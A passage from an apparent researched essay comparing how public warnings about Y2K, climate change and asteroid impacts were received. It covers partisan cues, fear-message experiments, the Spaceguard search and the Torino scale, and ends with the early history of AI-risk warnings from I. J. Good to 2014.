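Quiggin himself says that Italy did repair its critical systems, though not very thoroughly. Its experience is therefore good evidence that most other systems could have waited, but not that banks, hospitals and benefit offices would have been safe without repairs. Hardly any country with many computers left those systems alone, so nobody knows whether they would have failed.

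The fault was real and harmed people, but the forecasts of general collapse were wrong, chiefly about embedded chips. In late 1998 and early 1999 analysts expected 2–3% of chips to fail, whereas tests in the last quarter of 1999 found a failure rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. The committee defended the spending on the basis of what experts believed when it was taking evidence, while Quiggin thinks the case for a cheaper approach was decisive by mid-1999. No government published a serious comparison of costs and benefits afterwards, and Australia accounted for its whole programme in 17 pages.

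### The prevention paradox

Both sides expected a quiet New Year in the United States, because engineers thought they had fixed the problem and sceptics thought there had been little to fix. The quiet was therefore almost no evidence about who was right, but many people took it as proof of a hoax. A commenter on Quiggin's post described this prevention paradox from the side of those who prepare. If they prepare and nothing happens, he wrote, the press calls it a waste of money, and if they don't prepare and nothing happens, the press calls them lucky but stupid.

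The paradox can also protect people who exaggerate. Quiggin points out that anyone who recommended a full programme of repairs took little risk, because they could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong. A manager who recommended waiting would save some money if he was right but take the blame, perhaps in court, if he was wrong. Testing a claim of prevention therefore requires a comparison, such as with organisations that did not prepare. That comparison supports the engineers on some systems and the sceptics on many more. Many of the specialists who still believe the danger was real are also judging their own work.

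On 6 January 2000, *Rankin On Thursday* (Rankin, 2000), a New Zealand column that defended the spending, reported that some people already called the scare a conspiracy by computer consultants. Others soon used it to argue against different warnings. Quiggin (2009) recalls in *An echo of Y2K* that climate sceptics had mostly gone along with the alarm before the date. After the date passed quietly, the bug became one of their standard examples of a false alarm, and the IPA, a free-market think tank in Australia, started using it on 15 January 2000. Quiggin had been right to doubt the bug, but he thinks the comparison is a poor one, since decades of research support the warnings about climate and almost no peer-reviewed work had assessed the bug. He believes most people now remember it as one more false alarm, though this is his impression and not a poll result.

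### The comparison with AI

In September 2026 David Strom, a writer for the conservative American site HotAir, applied the comparison to AI in *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID* (Strom, 2026). He opens by claiming that circumstantial evidence suggests someone planned the AI panic in advance and staged the incidents that set it off, though he admits there is no direct proof. He explained the motive in a second essay that day, *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped* (Strom, 2026), arguing that AI companies want to form a cartel and that frightened people are easier to manipulate. He thinks the dangers of cyber attacks, weapons development and fraud are real, and that the machine uprising of the *Terminator* films distracts from them. Strom's account is closer to the January 2000 theory of a consultants' conspiracy than to Quiggin's argument, which did not depend on anyone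 having planned the scare.

Other writers have made the same comparison. When people told Briggs that nobody could unplug AI, he wrote in *AI Is Driving Many Crazy* that it was "like Y2K was infected by covid". In November 2026 the website WorldNetDaily published Smith's essay *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective*. The columnist Peggy Noonan reversed the comparison in *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It's Real*. She takes up an acquaintance's idea that computers did not cause the expected havoc in 2000 but have been causing it slowly ever since.

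The comparison has limits. Bryan (2026), in *10 ways the AI Apocalypse Is Not Like Y2K*, a post on a personal blog, notes that the bug had a deadline and a known repair, while AI risk has neither. Nobody wanted the bug, but companies are making AI more powerful on purpose. Programmers could also set a computer's clock forward to 2000 and see what broke, but no one can test an AI system that does not exist yet. Sceptics can fairly say that this makes forecasts of an AI catastrophe harder to check than forecasts about the bug. But the quiet outcome of 2000 is weak evidence against those forecasts, because it was partly due to repairs that engineers knew how to make.

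## Climate change and party politics

When climate sceptics began citing the year 2000 bug as a false alarm, American voters were much less divided over climate change than they are now. Global warming had become national news in June 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99% confident the Earth was warming. He also said that the greenhouse effect, in which carbon dioxide and other gases trap heat, was already changing the climate. Neither party was identified with the issue, and George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president that year, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect".

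Climate scientists have since come to agree almost unanimously that people are causing the warming, but Republican voters have become less likely to think so. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* gives results from a March 2026 survey and earlier answers to the same questions. In 2001 a majority of each party blamed human pollution for the warming, and the gap between the parties grew from 20 points that year to 62 points in 2026.

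| Share who agree (March 2026 unless stated) | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pollution is the main cause, 2001 | 72% | 59% | 52% |
| Human pollution is the main cause | 90% | 65% | 28% |
| The effects have already begun | 82% | 66% | 28% |
| Warming will threaten their way of life | 68% | 47% | 12% |
| The news exaggerates the problem | 3% | 30% | 71% |

Other pollsters find much the same. According to the Pew Research Center (2026), 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans think the federal government does too little about climate change, and the gap has been at least 51 points since Pew first asked the question in 2018.

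The American public as a whole still believes the warnings about climate change. 44% of adults worry "a great deal" about it, two points below the record, and 45% expect it to threaten their own way of life, up from 25% in 1997. Independents agree with the scientists somewhat more than they did in 2001. Belief has fallen mainly among Republicans, only 6% of whom worry a great deal, the lowest share Gallup has recorded. This decline has mattered because President Donald Trump's administration has cast doubt on climate change and moved to reverse his Democratic predecessors' policies. Some people who feared publicity for AI risk had this precedent in mind.

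### How voters take positions from politicians

Few voters can check a climate model. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) describes how people use mental shortcuts on such subjects, and a common one is to follow what the politicians they support say. A Republican who hears a trusted senator dismiss global warming has some reason to doubt it. He may also conclude that something is wrong with climate action because a Democrat he distrusts calls for it, even if no Republican has mentioned it. The same speech can therefore persuade a politician's supporters and put off people who dislike him.

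If voters learn their doubts this way, those who follow the news should doubt more, because they hear more cues. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared two subjects on which many American conservatives reject the scientific consensus. News consumption was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' scepticism about climate change, but it had no influence on their rejection of evolution. Conservatives who reject evolution evidently learn to do so elsewhere, most plausibly in church. So a general hostility to science can't explain the doubts about climate, and more attention to the subject did not remove them.

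Democrats and Republicans were already 20 points apart on climate change in 2001, five years before Al Gore, the former Democratic vice-president, presented the case for alarm in the 2006 film *An Inconvenient Truth*. This conflicts with the popular account that Gore caused the split because Republicans rejected the science when he explained it. The psychologist Jon Krosnick and his colleagues had polled Americans before and after President Clinton's campaign for the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit emissions, in the autumn of 1997. Average opinion hardly changed, but strong Democrats and strong Republicans moved apart.

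The film also seems to have had little effect on Republicans in either direction. A commentary on the website Big Think, written when Gallup published its next annual survey, noted that 2006 had brought global warming record media attention. Worry had climbed further among Democrats, while the great majority of Republicans remained unmoved. Big Think's *Gallup Analysis* reports that the sociologist Riley Dunlap took a similar view, that voters on each side were following their own party's leaders. Belief in a human cause fell to 50% in 2010, the lowest in Gallup's series, but some researchers attribute the dip in those years to the recession, when people had more immediate worries.

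Gore may still have mattered as a politician. He was vice-president during the Kyoto campaign and flew to the negotiations, so Republicans already associated him with climate change from years of ordinary politics before the film came out. If party cues explain the split, the film repeated that association.

### Party leaders or paid doubt

Many historians and sociologists blame the fossil fuel industry instead. The best-known account is *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), in which Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway follow a small group of scientists who disputed the harm from tobacco smoke and acid rain before they disputed global warming. One of them, S. Fred Singer, also argued against nuclear winter. Companies and conservative foundations funded think tanks that published these doubts, and journalists who wanted to hear both sides gave them space. On this account, Republicans grew sceptical as a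 result of this spending.

Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, put more weight on what Democrats said. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism for each quarter from 2001 to 2014, and for each year from 1986 to 2014. They then used a computer to search news coverage for possible influences on opinion, such as statements by politicians of each party, and tested which rose and fell with scepticism. Cues from party leaders did, especially those from Democrats, and the pattern held among Republican voters. They also showed party cues to 3,000 Americans, recruited through an online marketplace for paid tasks, to test whether the cues can cause scepticism. They concluded that Democratic leaders had provoked a backlash.

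An essay from the Breakthrough Institute makes the same argument against the usual story that climate denial came from paid efforts to spread doubt. It argues that Republicans heard about the dangers of climate change overwhelmingly from politicians whose party and ideology they opposed, and that even mainstream conservative outlets carried a more mixed message than the usual story implies.

There is little data for choosing between several explanations. The quarterly series covers 14 years and has only 56 points, and the longer series has 29. Democratic speeches, news coverage and industry spending were all changing over the same period, which makes their effects hard to separate. The experiment shows that cues can change what people tell a pollster, but not that they did so in the 1990s. Measuring news coverage will also miss some of the influence of industry spending. If an oil company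 funds a think tank and the think tank persuades a senator, voters hear only the senator, and the researcher records a party cue. Industry may have shaped what Republican leaders believed while party loyalty determined what their voters believed.

Republicans don't reject everything Democrats say, so the backlash also needs an explanation. One likely reason is that Democrats proposed taxes and regulation as remedies. The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay reported in 2014 that Republicans accepted a forecast of warming more readily when the proposed solution was green technology and the free market than when it was regulation. Pentagon officials had likewise objected mainly to the proposed remedy in the debate over nuclear winter.

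Climate campaigners could hardly have kept Democrats out of the subject, because limiting emissions takes legislation and legislators belong to parties. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), a computer analysis of speeches in Congress between 1996 and 2015, argues that party leaders' statements as elected representatives are critically important to public opinion. It found that their speeches on climate followed news stories and outside events, for better and for worse. Campaigners could have recruited more Republicans early on to give Republican voters someone to follow, but it is much harder to see how silence would have produced a law.

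### The ice age of the 1970s

Climate sceptics also argued that scientists had reversed themselves, agreeing in the 1970s that an ice age was coming and then switching to global warming when the weather changed. Peterson, Connolley and Fleck (2008), in *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus*, checked this story against the magazines and scientific journals of the time.

The magazines had some evidence of cooling to report. In 1963 J. Murray Mitchell used records from nearly 200 weather stations to show that the Earth had been cooling since about 1940. Satellites recorded more snow and ice in the Northern Hemisphere, and the winters of 1972 and 1973 were severe in Asia and parts of North America. Reid Bryson, a climate researcher at the University of Wisconsin, blamed the cooling on dust and smoke from human activity, which block sunlight. In 1971 Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen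 Schneider calculated that a fourfold increase in such particles might trigger an ice age. Critics soon found mistakes, and by 1975 Schneider had published a correction. The 1971 paper had overestimated the cooling from particles and underestimated the warming from carbon dioxide.

In the 1970s, editors put the prospect of an ice age in headlines and the doubts further down. In 1973 *Science Digest* told readers to brace themselves for another ice age soon, then explained that "soon" meant between 200 and 2,000 years. *Time* wrote in 1974 that strange weather might signal a coming ice age, but the only scientist it named as making a projection thought the cooling might be temporary. In 1975 *Newsweek*'s "The Cooling World" warned of a drastic decline in food production and mentioned spreading black soot on the Arctic ice cap to melt it. It quoted four scientists by name, none of whom offered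 a forecast. That year the *New York Times* ran one headline about major cooling that might be ahead and another about scientists seeing a warming trend. *The Cooling*, a popular book, predicted that billions could die by 2050, although the climatologist Reid Bryson wrote in its preface that there were very few pages he could accept without question.

Peterson and colleagues searched journal archives for papers from 1965 to 1979 about climate over the coming decades or century. They found 7 papers that pointed to cooling, 44 that pointed to warming and 20 that were neutral. Other scientists had cited the warming papers 2,043 times by 1983, and the cooling papers 325 times. Only two papers, one cooling and one warming, got the direction of the effect they studied wrong.

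A paper could count towards warming if it only calculated the effect of doubling carbon dioxide, without forecasting a doubling. The count is therefore a better measure of where research was heading than of what scientists expected. Warming also had a smaller lead when the magazine articles appeared. Of the papers listed up to the end of 1974, 13 point to warming, 5 to cooling and 10 to neither. A reporter who asked scientists in 1975 would have found them unsure, with no consensus on cooling. The uncertainty then narrowed quickly. In 1977 a survey of 24 eminent climatologists found that they tended to expect slight warming. In 1979 a National Research Council panel, whose report did not mention an ice age, estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by 1.5 to 4.5 °C.

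Politicians revived the magazine stories a generation later. In a 2003 Senate speech, Senator James Inhofe relied heavily on press coverage, including the *Newsweek* story. He also repeated a quotation from a 1972 National Science Board report, which the former energy secretary James Schlesinger had used in the *Washington Post*. It said that the present warm period "should be drawing to an end" and that the next glacial age would follow. Both men left out the words "some 20,000 years from now" and the next sentence, which said that human interference had possibly, or even probably, already put the climate on a different path. Michael Crichton, whose novel *Prey* had spread the idea of grey goo, had a character in *State of Fear* (2004) claim that all the climate scientists of the 1970s had believed an ice age was coming. Ten years after the count appeared, Kirtley (2018), in *The 1970s Global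 Cooling Zombie Myth*, was still describing the tricks that kept the story going.

Ehrlich had made his failed forecasts himself, whereas climate scientists took the blame for a forecast that was mostly the work of editors. Most of them had given no such warning, so warning the public more cautiously would not have protected them. The damage the story did is harder to judge. Republican leaders used it to justify a position they already held, and nobody seems to have measured how many voters it persuaded.

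### Experiments on frightening messages

A separate worry is that climate campaigners lose people by frightening them. The psychology paper most often cited for this is *Apocalypse Soon?* (Feinberg and Willer, 2011). The paper starts from the idea that many people need to believe the world is just, orderly and stable. A warning that innocent children will suffer for what their parents did threatens this belief, and people can protect it by deciding that the warning is false.

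In the first of two experiments described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, researchers measured the political attitudes of 97 Berkeley undergraduates, their scepticism about global warming and how strongly they believed in a just world. The students then read a warning about global warming that ended either with possible solutions or with disaster and no way out. The hopeless version increased scepticism among students who believed strongly in a just world, and the version with solutions reduced it. Neither effect appeared among students whose belief was weak.

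For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 45 volunteers online. Half unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", meant to briefly strengthen their belief in a just world, while the others unscrambled sentences with the opposite message. All then watched the same alarming videos. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* reports that scepticism was 29% higher in the group that had read that justice prevails. The experiment didn't test a gentler video, so it can't show that one would have worked better.

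In *Why science-based dire warnings are an essential part of good climate messaging*, the campaigning website ThinkProgress objected to the small and unrepresentative samples. The objection is serious. An experiment that splits 45 people between two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.85 standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals typically differ from the average). Messages rarely change beliefs that much. For the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, researchers would need nearly 1,600 people in each group. Small studies that report an effect therefore tend to exaggerate it, and some of the reported effects do not exist.

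Willer and Feinberg came to share this concern. In 2021, Willer, Abeles and colleagues, in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, called the original studies underpowered, noted that public opinion had since shifted, and proposed several replications with 6,860 participants in total. In 2018, Chris Skurka and his colleagues had found the opposite of the original studies: a threatening message about climate change made young adults see more risk and plan more activism. Those effects did not reappear when Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same materials and a similar sample in *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*.

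Larger experiments have found small effects in both directions. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) compared two messages among 10,527 people. One said scientists agree that people are causing climate change, and the other added that scientists also agree it is a crisis. The first message corrected people's ideas about what scientists think by nearly half a standard deviation, but moved their own beliefs about the climate by only about a tenth of a standard deviation or less. Adding the statement about a crisis neither helped nor hurt. The participants came from online convenience samples, so they do not represent their countries, but a sample this large should have revealed a strong backlash against the word "crisis".

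The biggest test compared 11 ways of encouraging people to act on climate change. Anthropocene's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) reports that nearly 250 researchers recruited more than 59,000 participants in 63 countries. In one approach, people read facts about the effects of climate change in the gloomy style that campaigners often use. The researchers then measured belief, support for climate policies, willingness to share information on social media, and effort on a tedious task that paid for real trees to be planted.

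The gloomy facts raised sharing by about 12%, more than any other method, but people who had read them did less of the work that planted trees. None of the 11 methods increased tree planting, and the gains on other measures were small and mostly limited to people who were not already sceptical. Writing a letter to a child of the next generation raised policy support more than the gloomy facts did, and Anthropocene's *Many people believe climate change is happening but most don't act* (2025) notes that it worked even on the political right in the United States. Frightening messages thus seem better at spreading a warning than at getting people to act on it. They did not make people disbelieve the warning, which Feinberg and Willer had feared they would.

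## Asteroid impacts, a concern that escaped ridicule

Scientists who studied asteroid impacts had to live down a bestseller, much as climate scientists had to answer for magazine stories about an ice age that few of them had predicted. In *Worlds in Collision* (1950), the Russian-born psychoanalyst Immanuel Velikovsky claimed that around 1500 BC a comet broke away from Jupiter, passed close to the Earth several times and became the planet Venus. He said it parted the Red Sea and dropped the food that kept the Israelites alive in the desert. He relied largely on ancient myths, which he read as humanity's repressed memories of real disasters. According to a London Review of Books review of Michael Gordin's history of the affair, *Worlds in Collision* stayed on the American bestseller lists for months, and two decades later Velikovsky was lecturing to large student audiences.

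Some scientists, notably at Harvard, tried to stop Velikovsky's book by threatening to boycott textbooks from its publisher, Macmillan. Macmillan passed the rights to Doubleday and let the editor go. A scientist who had planned a planetarium show on the theory lost his museum post and never had a scientific job again. The protests did little to slow Velikovsky's rise, as Times Higher Education's *The Pseudoscience Wars* notes, and his theory could even explain them as scientists repressing the memory too. The Harvard Crimson's *Some Should Not Be Heard* (1977) reports that Carl Sagan and others came to think that ignoring and slandering Velikovsky had made him a martyr. Sagan then suggested a public confrontation, which the American Association for the Advancement of Science staged in 1974.

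Velikovsky made catastrophes from space an embarrassing subject, but he probably didn't cause scientists to neglect them, because they were already doing so. In 1941 the astronomer Fletcher Watson estimated how often asteroids hit the Earth, and in 1949 Ralph Baldwin warned that impacts could happen again. Neither prompted much research. Palmer (2012), in *Science and Catastrophism, from Velikovsky to the Present Day*, points out that by 1950 the belief that the Earth changes only gradually had dominated science for a century. Gordin thinks scientists reacted so angrily to Velikovsky because they felt insecure about the influence they had gained in the war.

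Velikovsky's notoriety did not silence everyone. The Nobel laureate Harold Urey complained in 1964, with Velikovsky in mind, that anyone could now publish anything, yet in 1973 he suggested that impacts might explain mass extinctions. But a Nobel laureate had less to fear than a graduate student, and students who avoided the subject would have left no record of doing so.

The astronomers who later took up the subject were careful to distinguish themselves from Velikovsky. David Morrison had attacked him in a 1972 letter to *Physics Today* titled *Velikovsky rebutted*. When Morrison and Clark Chapman wrote *Cosmic Catastrophes*, a popular book that warned of future impacts, they devoted a chapter titled *Catastrophism Gone Wild* to Velikovsky (Chapman and Morrison, 1989).

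### From iridium to Spaceguard

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel published evidence that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but much more common in meteorites. At Gubbio in Italy, a thin layer of clay from the time of the extinction held about 30 times as much iridium as the rock around it. The team assumed that dust from an impact had settled over the whole globe, estimated how much iridium the dust contained, and calculated that an asteroid about 10 km wide would have supplied that amount. Geologists could check this by looking for the same layer elsewhere. In 1991 they recognised the crater, buried in Mexico's Yucatán peninsula.

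Some scientists who accepted that an impact occurred 65 million years ago were reluctant to discuss future ones. In *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*, Chapman (1998) recalls that he and Morrison submitted an abstract, *Risk to Civilization*, to a 1988 conference on mass extinctions. It described impacts as a finite risk to the modern world. The organisers at first rejected it, partly because they feared that raising present dangers would distort a rational discussion of the past. On appeal, they allowed a poster but not a talk. *Science* later declined to send the pair's article to reviewers, and *Nature* published it in 1994.

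Ridicule does not explain every delay. A NASA workshop had reached similar conclusions in 1981, but its report was never published. Some suspected that NASA had suppressed it because it discussed using nuclear weapons in space. Chapman interviewed those involved and concluded that the chairman, the geologist Eugene Shoemaker, had taken on too much work and never finished the report.

In 1990 a House of Representatives committee told NASA to study how to find dangerous asteroids and how to deflect them. Morrison chaired the study on finding them, which took the name Spaceguard from a science fiction novel by Arthur C. Clarke. His committee's 1992 report proposed six telescopes, costing $50m to build and $10m a year to run, to find 90% of the Earth-crossing asteroids wider than 1 km within 25 years. Its chapter *Hazard of Cosmic Impacts* put the chance of an impact that would destroy crops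 worldwide at very roughly 1 in 10,000 in a lifetime.

Such an impact might kill a quarter of humanity. If the chance is one in 500,000 a year and the population is six billion, the average is 3,000 deaths a year. According to *Impact lethality and risks in today's world*, an analysis that Chapman worked on, this is comparable to the toll of floods or earthquakes. Officials could therefore compare the danger with others they already paid to reduce.

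### The giggle factor

Officials and journalists laughed at the concern anyway. In the Los Angeles Times article *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall*, American astronomers said they had trouble overcoming "the giggle factor". When Vice President Dan Quayle, already a favourite target of comedians, expressed concern about impacts in a speech, columnists made fun of him. In testimony published by SpaceRef, Morrison recalled that around 1993 the work had very little support outside the House committee he was addressing.

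The second study did the subject more harm. Its participants met at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in early 1992, with reporters kept out. Edward Teller, who had also opposed the nuclear winter theory, wanted to practise on a real asteroid with a nuclear bomb. His colleague Lowell Wood argued that small asteroids, the kind that suited missile-defence technology, were a great danger, although they burn up in the atmosphere. Journalists suspected that weapons scientists were looking for work after the Cold War. Chapman asked the organisers to leave his name off the report. Sagan feared that anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it.

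NASA printed few copies of the two reports and issued no press releases. It had announced about $1.5m for research on the hazard, but had cut this to less than $500,000 by the time it awarded the money in 1993. Chapman attributes this at least partly to the giggle factor and the row over Teller. He also says that the NASA official in charge thought the search would take money from the basic science he preferred. Morrison told Salon (1997) that there were still fewer people searching for asteroids than working in a typical McDonald's.

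### Jupiter and Hollywood

In July 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter. Astronomers had predicted the collision, and according to Davis's *Cosmic Dancers on History's Stage*, hundreds of millions of people watched the pictures from the Hubble Space Telescope. The impacts left black marks as large as the Earth, which amateurs could see through small telescopes. Before the last fragment hit, Congress asked NASA for a plan to find the most dangerous asteroids.

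Even this brought little funding. A committee led by Shoemaker reported in 1995 that a ten-year search costing about $60m could find two-thirds of the threatening objects. NASA sent the report to Congress but recommended against starting the search because budgets were tight, and Congress held no hearings on it. In 1998 NASA was still spending only $1.4m to $1.8m a year on searches, and private donors paid for most of one leading programme.

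Two films about impacts came out in the summer of 1998. The makers of *Deep Impact* consulted scientists, including Shoemaker and his wife Carolyn, and Chapman thought they made few errors. He found *Armageddon*, in which Bruce Willis confronts an asteroid the size of Texas, preposterous in almost every respect. A poll in early 1993 had found that only a quarter of Americans had heard of the hazard. Chapman thought that few were still unaware of it after the films. By then, a false alarm had already embarrassed the astronomers.

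### The false alarm over 1997 XF11

On 11 March 1998 Brian Marsden, who ran the International Astronomical Union's clearing house for asteroid observations, announced that a mile-wide asteroid called 1997 XF11 was "virtually certain" to pass closer than the Moon in October 2028. He told the press that a collision was unlikely but "not entirely out of the question". The asteroid was world news by the next morning, and Time magazine put the energy of an impact at 300,000 megatons.

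*The Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (Chapman, 1999) explains what went wrong. Marsden's figures implied a large region through which the asteroid might pass. Astronomers who pictured this region as a circle with the Earth inside it calculated a chance of impact of at least one in a thousand. But observers usually know an asteroid's orbit much better than its position along that orbit, so the region was really a strip more than a thousand times longer than it was wide, and the Earth lay outside it. Within hours Paul Chodas and Don Yeomans of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory calculated that the chance of impact was effectively zero, but Marsden did not withdraw the warning that evening. The next day a colleague found the asteroid on photographs from 1990, and new calculations put it almost a million kilometres from the Earth in 2028.

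The *New York Post* ran the headline "Kiss Your Asteroid Goodbye!", and one reporter tried to prove that Marsden had been promoting *Deep Impact*. Marsden (1999) argued in his defense that his request for more data had turned up the old photographs, which was "science working at its best". Chapman replied that the photographs showed how far away the asteroid would pass, but that earlier data had already ruled out a collision. Anyone with the right software could have done the calculation two months before, but it was nobody's job.

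According to the Los Angeles Times (1998), astronomers funded by NASA agreed to stay silent about any threatening object for 48 hours while specialists checked its orbit, and then to give NASA another 24 hours before any announcement. Avoiding publicity could also cause trouble. In early 1999 the Italian astronomer Andrea Milani found that another asteroid had about one chance in a billion of hitting the Earth decades later. He sent his calculations to colleagues for review and then put them on his website without publicity. Benny Peiser, who ran an internet newsletter on asteroids, found them and alleged a cover-up, and newspapers around the world took up the story.

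The International Astronomical Union (2001) settled on a confidential technical review, in which specialists check the figures in an impact prediction before anyone makes it public. The review delays an announcement only briefly.

### The Torino scale

Astronomers meeting in Turin in June 1999 also endorsed the Torino scale, which Richard Binzel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised to describe predicted impacts to the public. It runs from 0 to 10 and combines the probability of a collision with the energy the object would release. An asteroid twice as wide as another releases eight times as much energy if both are made of the same material and travel at the same speed. An object scores 0 if it is very unlikely to hit or would burn up in the atmosphere. Scores of 8, 9 and 10 are for collisions that are certain to happen and would cause local, regional and global destruction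 respectively.

The asteroid Apophis shows how the two quantities combine. In December 2004 astronomers briefly gave it a 2.7% chance of hitting the Earth in April 2029. It is several hundred metres wide and could devastate a region, so it scored 4, the highest score any object has received. At the same odds, an asteroid that could destroy only a city would have scored 3, and Apophis would have scored 9 if it had been certain to hit. Astronomers soon used older images to rule out the 2029 impact.

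False alarms continued for a time after the scale was introduced. In 2003 journalists announced a threat from asteroid QQ47, which had scored 1, and the threat had disappeared by the end of the week. Time's *Apocalypse No* counted five earlier over-hyped warnings since 1997 and raised the concern that they would damage the asteroid hunters' reputation. At the time, the scale described objects scoring 1 as meriting "careful monitoring", which sounded more serious than astronomers meant. In 2005 they changed the wording to say that such a discovery was normal and no cause for public concern.

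### What the search achieved

In 1998 NASA committed to finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than 1 km within ten years. Chapman estimated in 1999 that astronomers had found 15–20% of them. They had found more than half by 2002 and reached 90% around 2011. Part of the early progress came from estimates of the total falling from about 1,600 to about 1,000. None of the large asteroids found so far is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. In 2005 Congress asked for 90% of near-Earth asteroids wider than 140 metres to be found by 2020, but by then astronomers had found only about two-fifths.

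NASA's budget for this work grew from about $4m in 2009 to $40m in 2014 and $150m in 2019, more than a decade after the films. The growth began when President Barack Obama planned to send astronauts to an asteroid. It continued after February 2013, when an object about 20 metres wide that nobody had detected exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. The blast injured about 1,500 people.

Some of the money paid for the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), the first attempt to deflect an asteroid. On 26 September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft at about 6 km a second into Dimorphos, a harmless body about 160 metres wide that circles a larger asteroid. The impact shortened Dimorphos's orbit of 11 hours 55 minutes by about 32 minutes. NASA had set 73 seconds as the minimum change for success. The method requires years of warning, but it uses no nuclear weapon, so it avoids much of the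 dispute that Teller started.

The rules on announcements had their hardest test in early 2025. On 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile spotted 2024 YR4, an asteroid 40 to 90 metres wide that could have hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. By late January, the estimated chance of impact had passed 1%, which gave the asteroid a score of 3. The International Asteroid Warning Network, a UN-backed group of observatories and space agencies, then issued a formal notice. NASA's estimate reached 3.1% on 18 February, the highest ever for an object of that size or larger. Six days later it was about 0.004%, and the score returned to 0.

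This rise and fall did not mean that anyone had made a mistake. Suppose that an asteroid could pass anywhere along a strip a million kilometres long, and that the Earth, nearly 13,000 km wide, lies on it. The chance of a hit is about 1.3%. New observations might shorten the strip to 400,000 km with the Earth still on it, which raises the chance to 3.2%. More observations usually show that the Earth lies off the strip, and the chance drops to almost nothing. Space agencies explained this in advance and published each new estimate, so the public could see the odds rise without concluding that disaster was approaching.

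### Why the films did no lasting harm

In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, some 60% of Americans said monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, more than for any other goal on the list. Only 12% said the same of sending astronauts to the Moon. Evidently the film *Armageddon*, released 25 years earlier, had not led people to dismiss the danger as fiction.

The films came out after the scientific case was already strong. Geologists had found the crater, Morrison's committee had published the odds, and Congress had been asking for a search since 1990. Viewers who wondered whether an impact could really happen could get an estimate of the odds from NASA. Drexler had no comparable estimate to offer readers of *Prey*. Still, publishing the odds in 1992 had not stopped the ridicule, so a measurable probability was not enough by itself. The collision with Jupiter showed that such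 impacts still happen, but NASA turned down a full search the following year.

It probably mattered more that the remedy was cheap, hurt no industry and gave neither party in Congress a reason to oppose it. In 1998 specialists thought that a programme costing about $4m a year to run might find most of the large asteroids in 20 years. Officials had rejected nuclear winter largely because of what its proponents wanted them to give up. A similar dispute over remedies arose on a smaller scale with asteroids, where the proposal that caused the most trouble was Teller's plan to explode nuclear weapons in space.

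The search for alien radio signals shows that a cheap programme can lose its government funding even when no industry opposes it. Its researchers also spoke of the giggle factor. In 1978 Senator William Proxmire gave NASA's plans a Golden Fleece, his award for wasteful public spending, and in 1981 he persuaded Congress to cut off the money. Sagan persuaded him to relent, and the funding resumed. NASA began its main search in October 1992 under a dull name, the High Resolution Microwave Survey. It cost about $12m a year, less than a thousandth of NASA's budget. A year later Senator Richard Bryan had it cancelled, joking that no Martian had yet asked to meet a leader, and private donors took over much of the work.

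In 1993 the searches for alien signals and for dangerous asteroids were in similar trouble. Researchers looking for alien signals had never detected one, could not calculate their chance of success, and could not name any harm that would follow if Congress cut their funding. Asteroid researchers could estimate how likely a disaster was, and a year later people watched a comet hit Jupiter. Bryan also wanted to save money at a time of large deficits, so ridicule may not have decided whether the alien search kept its funding.

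The agreed channel for asteroid warnings came too late to explain how the subject first gained respect, but it probably helped protect that respect. The channel was improvised for some years. In January 2004, about 36 hours before President George W. Bush was due to give a speech on space policy, a telescope in New Mexico recorded an object that seemed likely to hit the Earth. According to an account on SpaceRef, astronomers ruled out the impact in less than half a day, largely through unofficial and often unpaid work.

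## How AI risk reached a mass audience, and what people came to believe

Films about dangerous AI appeared before researchers had built any machine that could plan and act like the ones on screen, whereas Hollywood took up asteroids after astronomers had published the odds of an impact. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than people could design still better machines. He thought people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good then advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and *The Terminator* followed in 1984. Most researchers treated the machines in these films as fiction.

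Many still took that view in 2009, when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main American society, reported the conclusions of a panel on the long-term future of AI. The panel was sceptical of Good's "intelligence explosion" and of any large-scale loss of control, but it recommended research on how to understand and check the behaviour of complex systems, which is much of what AI safety researchers later set out to do.

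### The warnings of 2014

In 2013, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the main AI textbook, began speaking publicly about the risk of losing control of AI, on a panel at a large AI conference. In April 2014 he and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published an article about this risk, timed to the release of *Transcendence*, a film in which Johnny Depp plays a scientist whose mind lives on in a computer. They warned readers not to dismiss intelligent machines as science fiction. They wrote that AI's effects would depend at first on who controlled it, and in the long run on whether anyone could control it.

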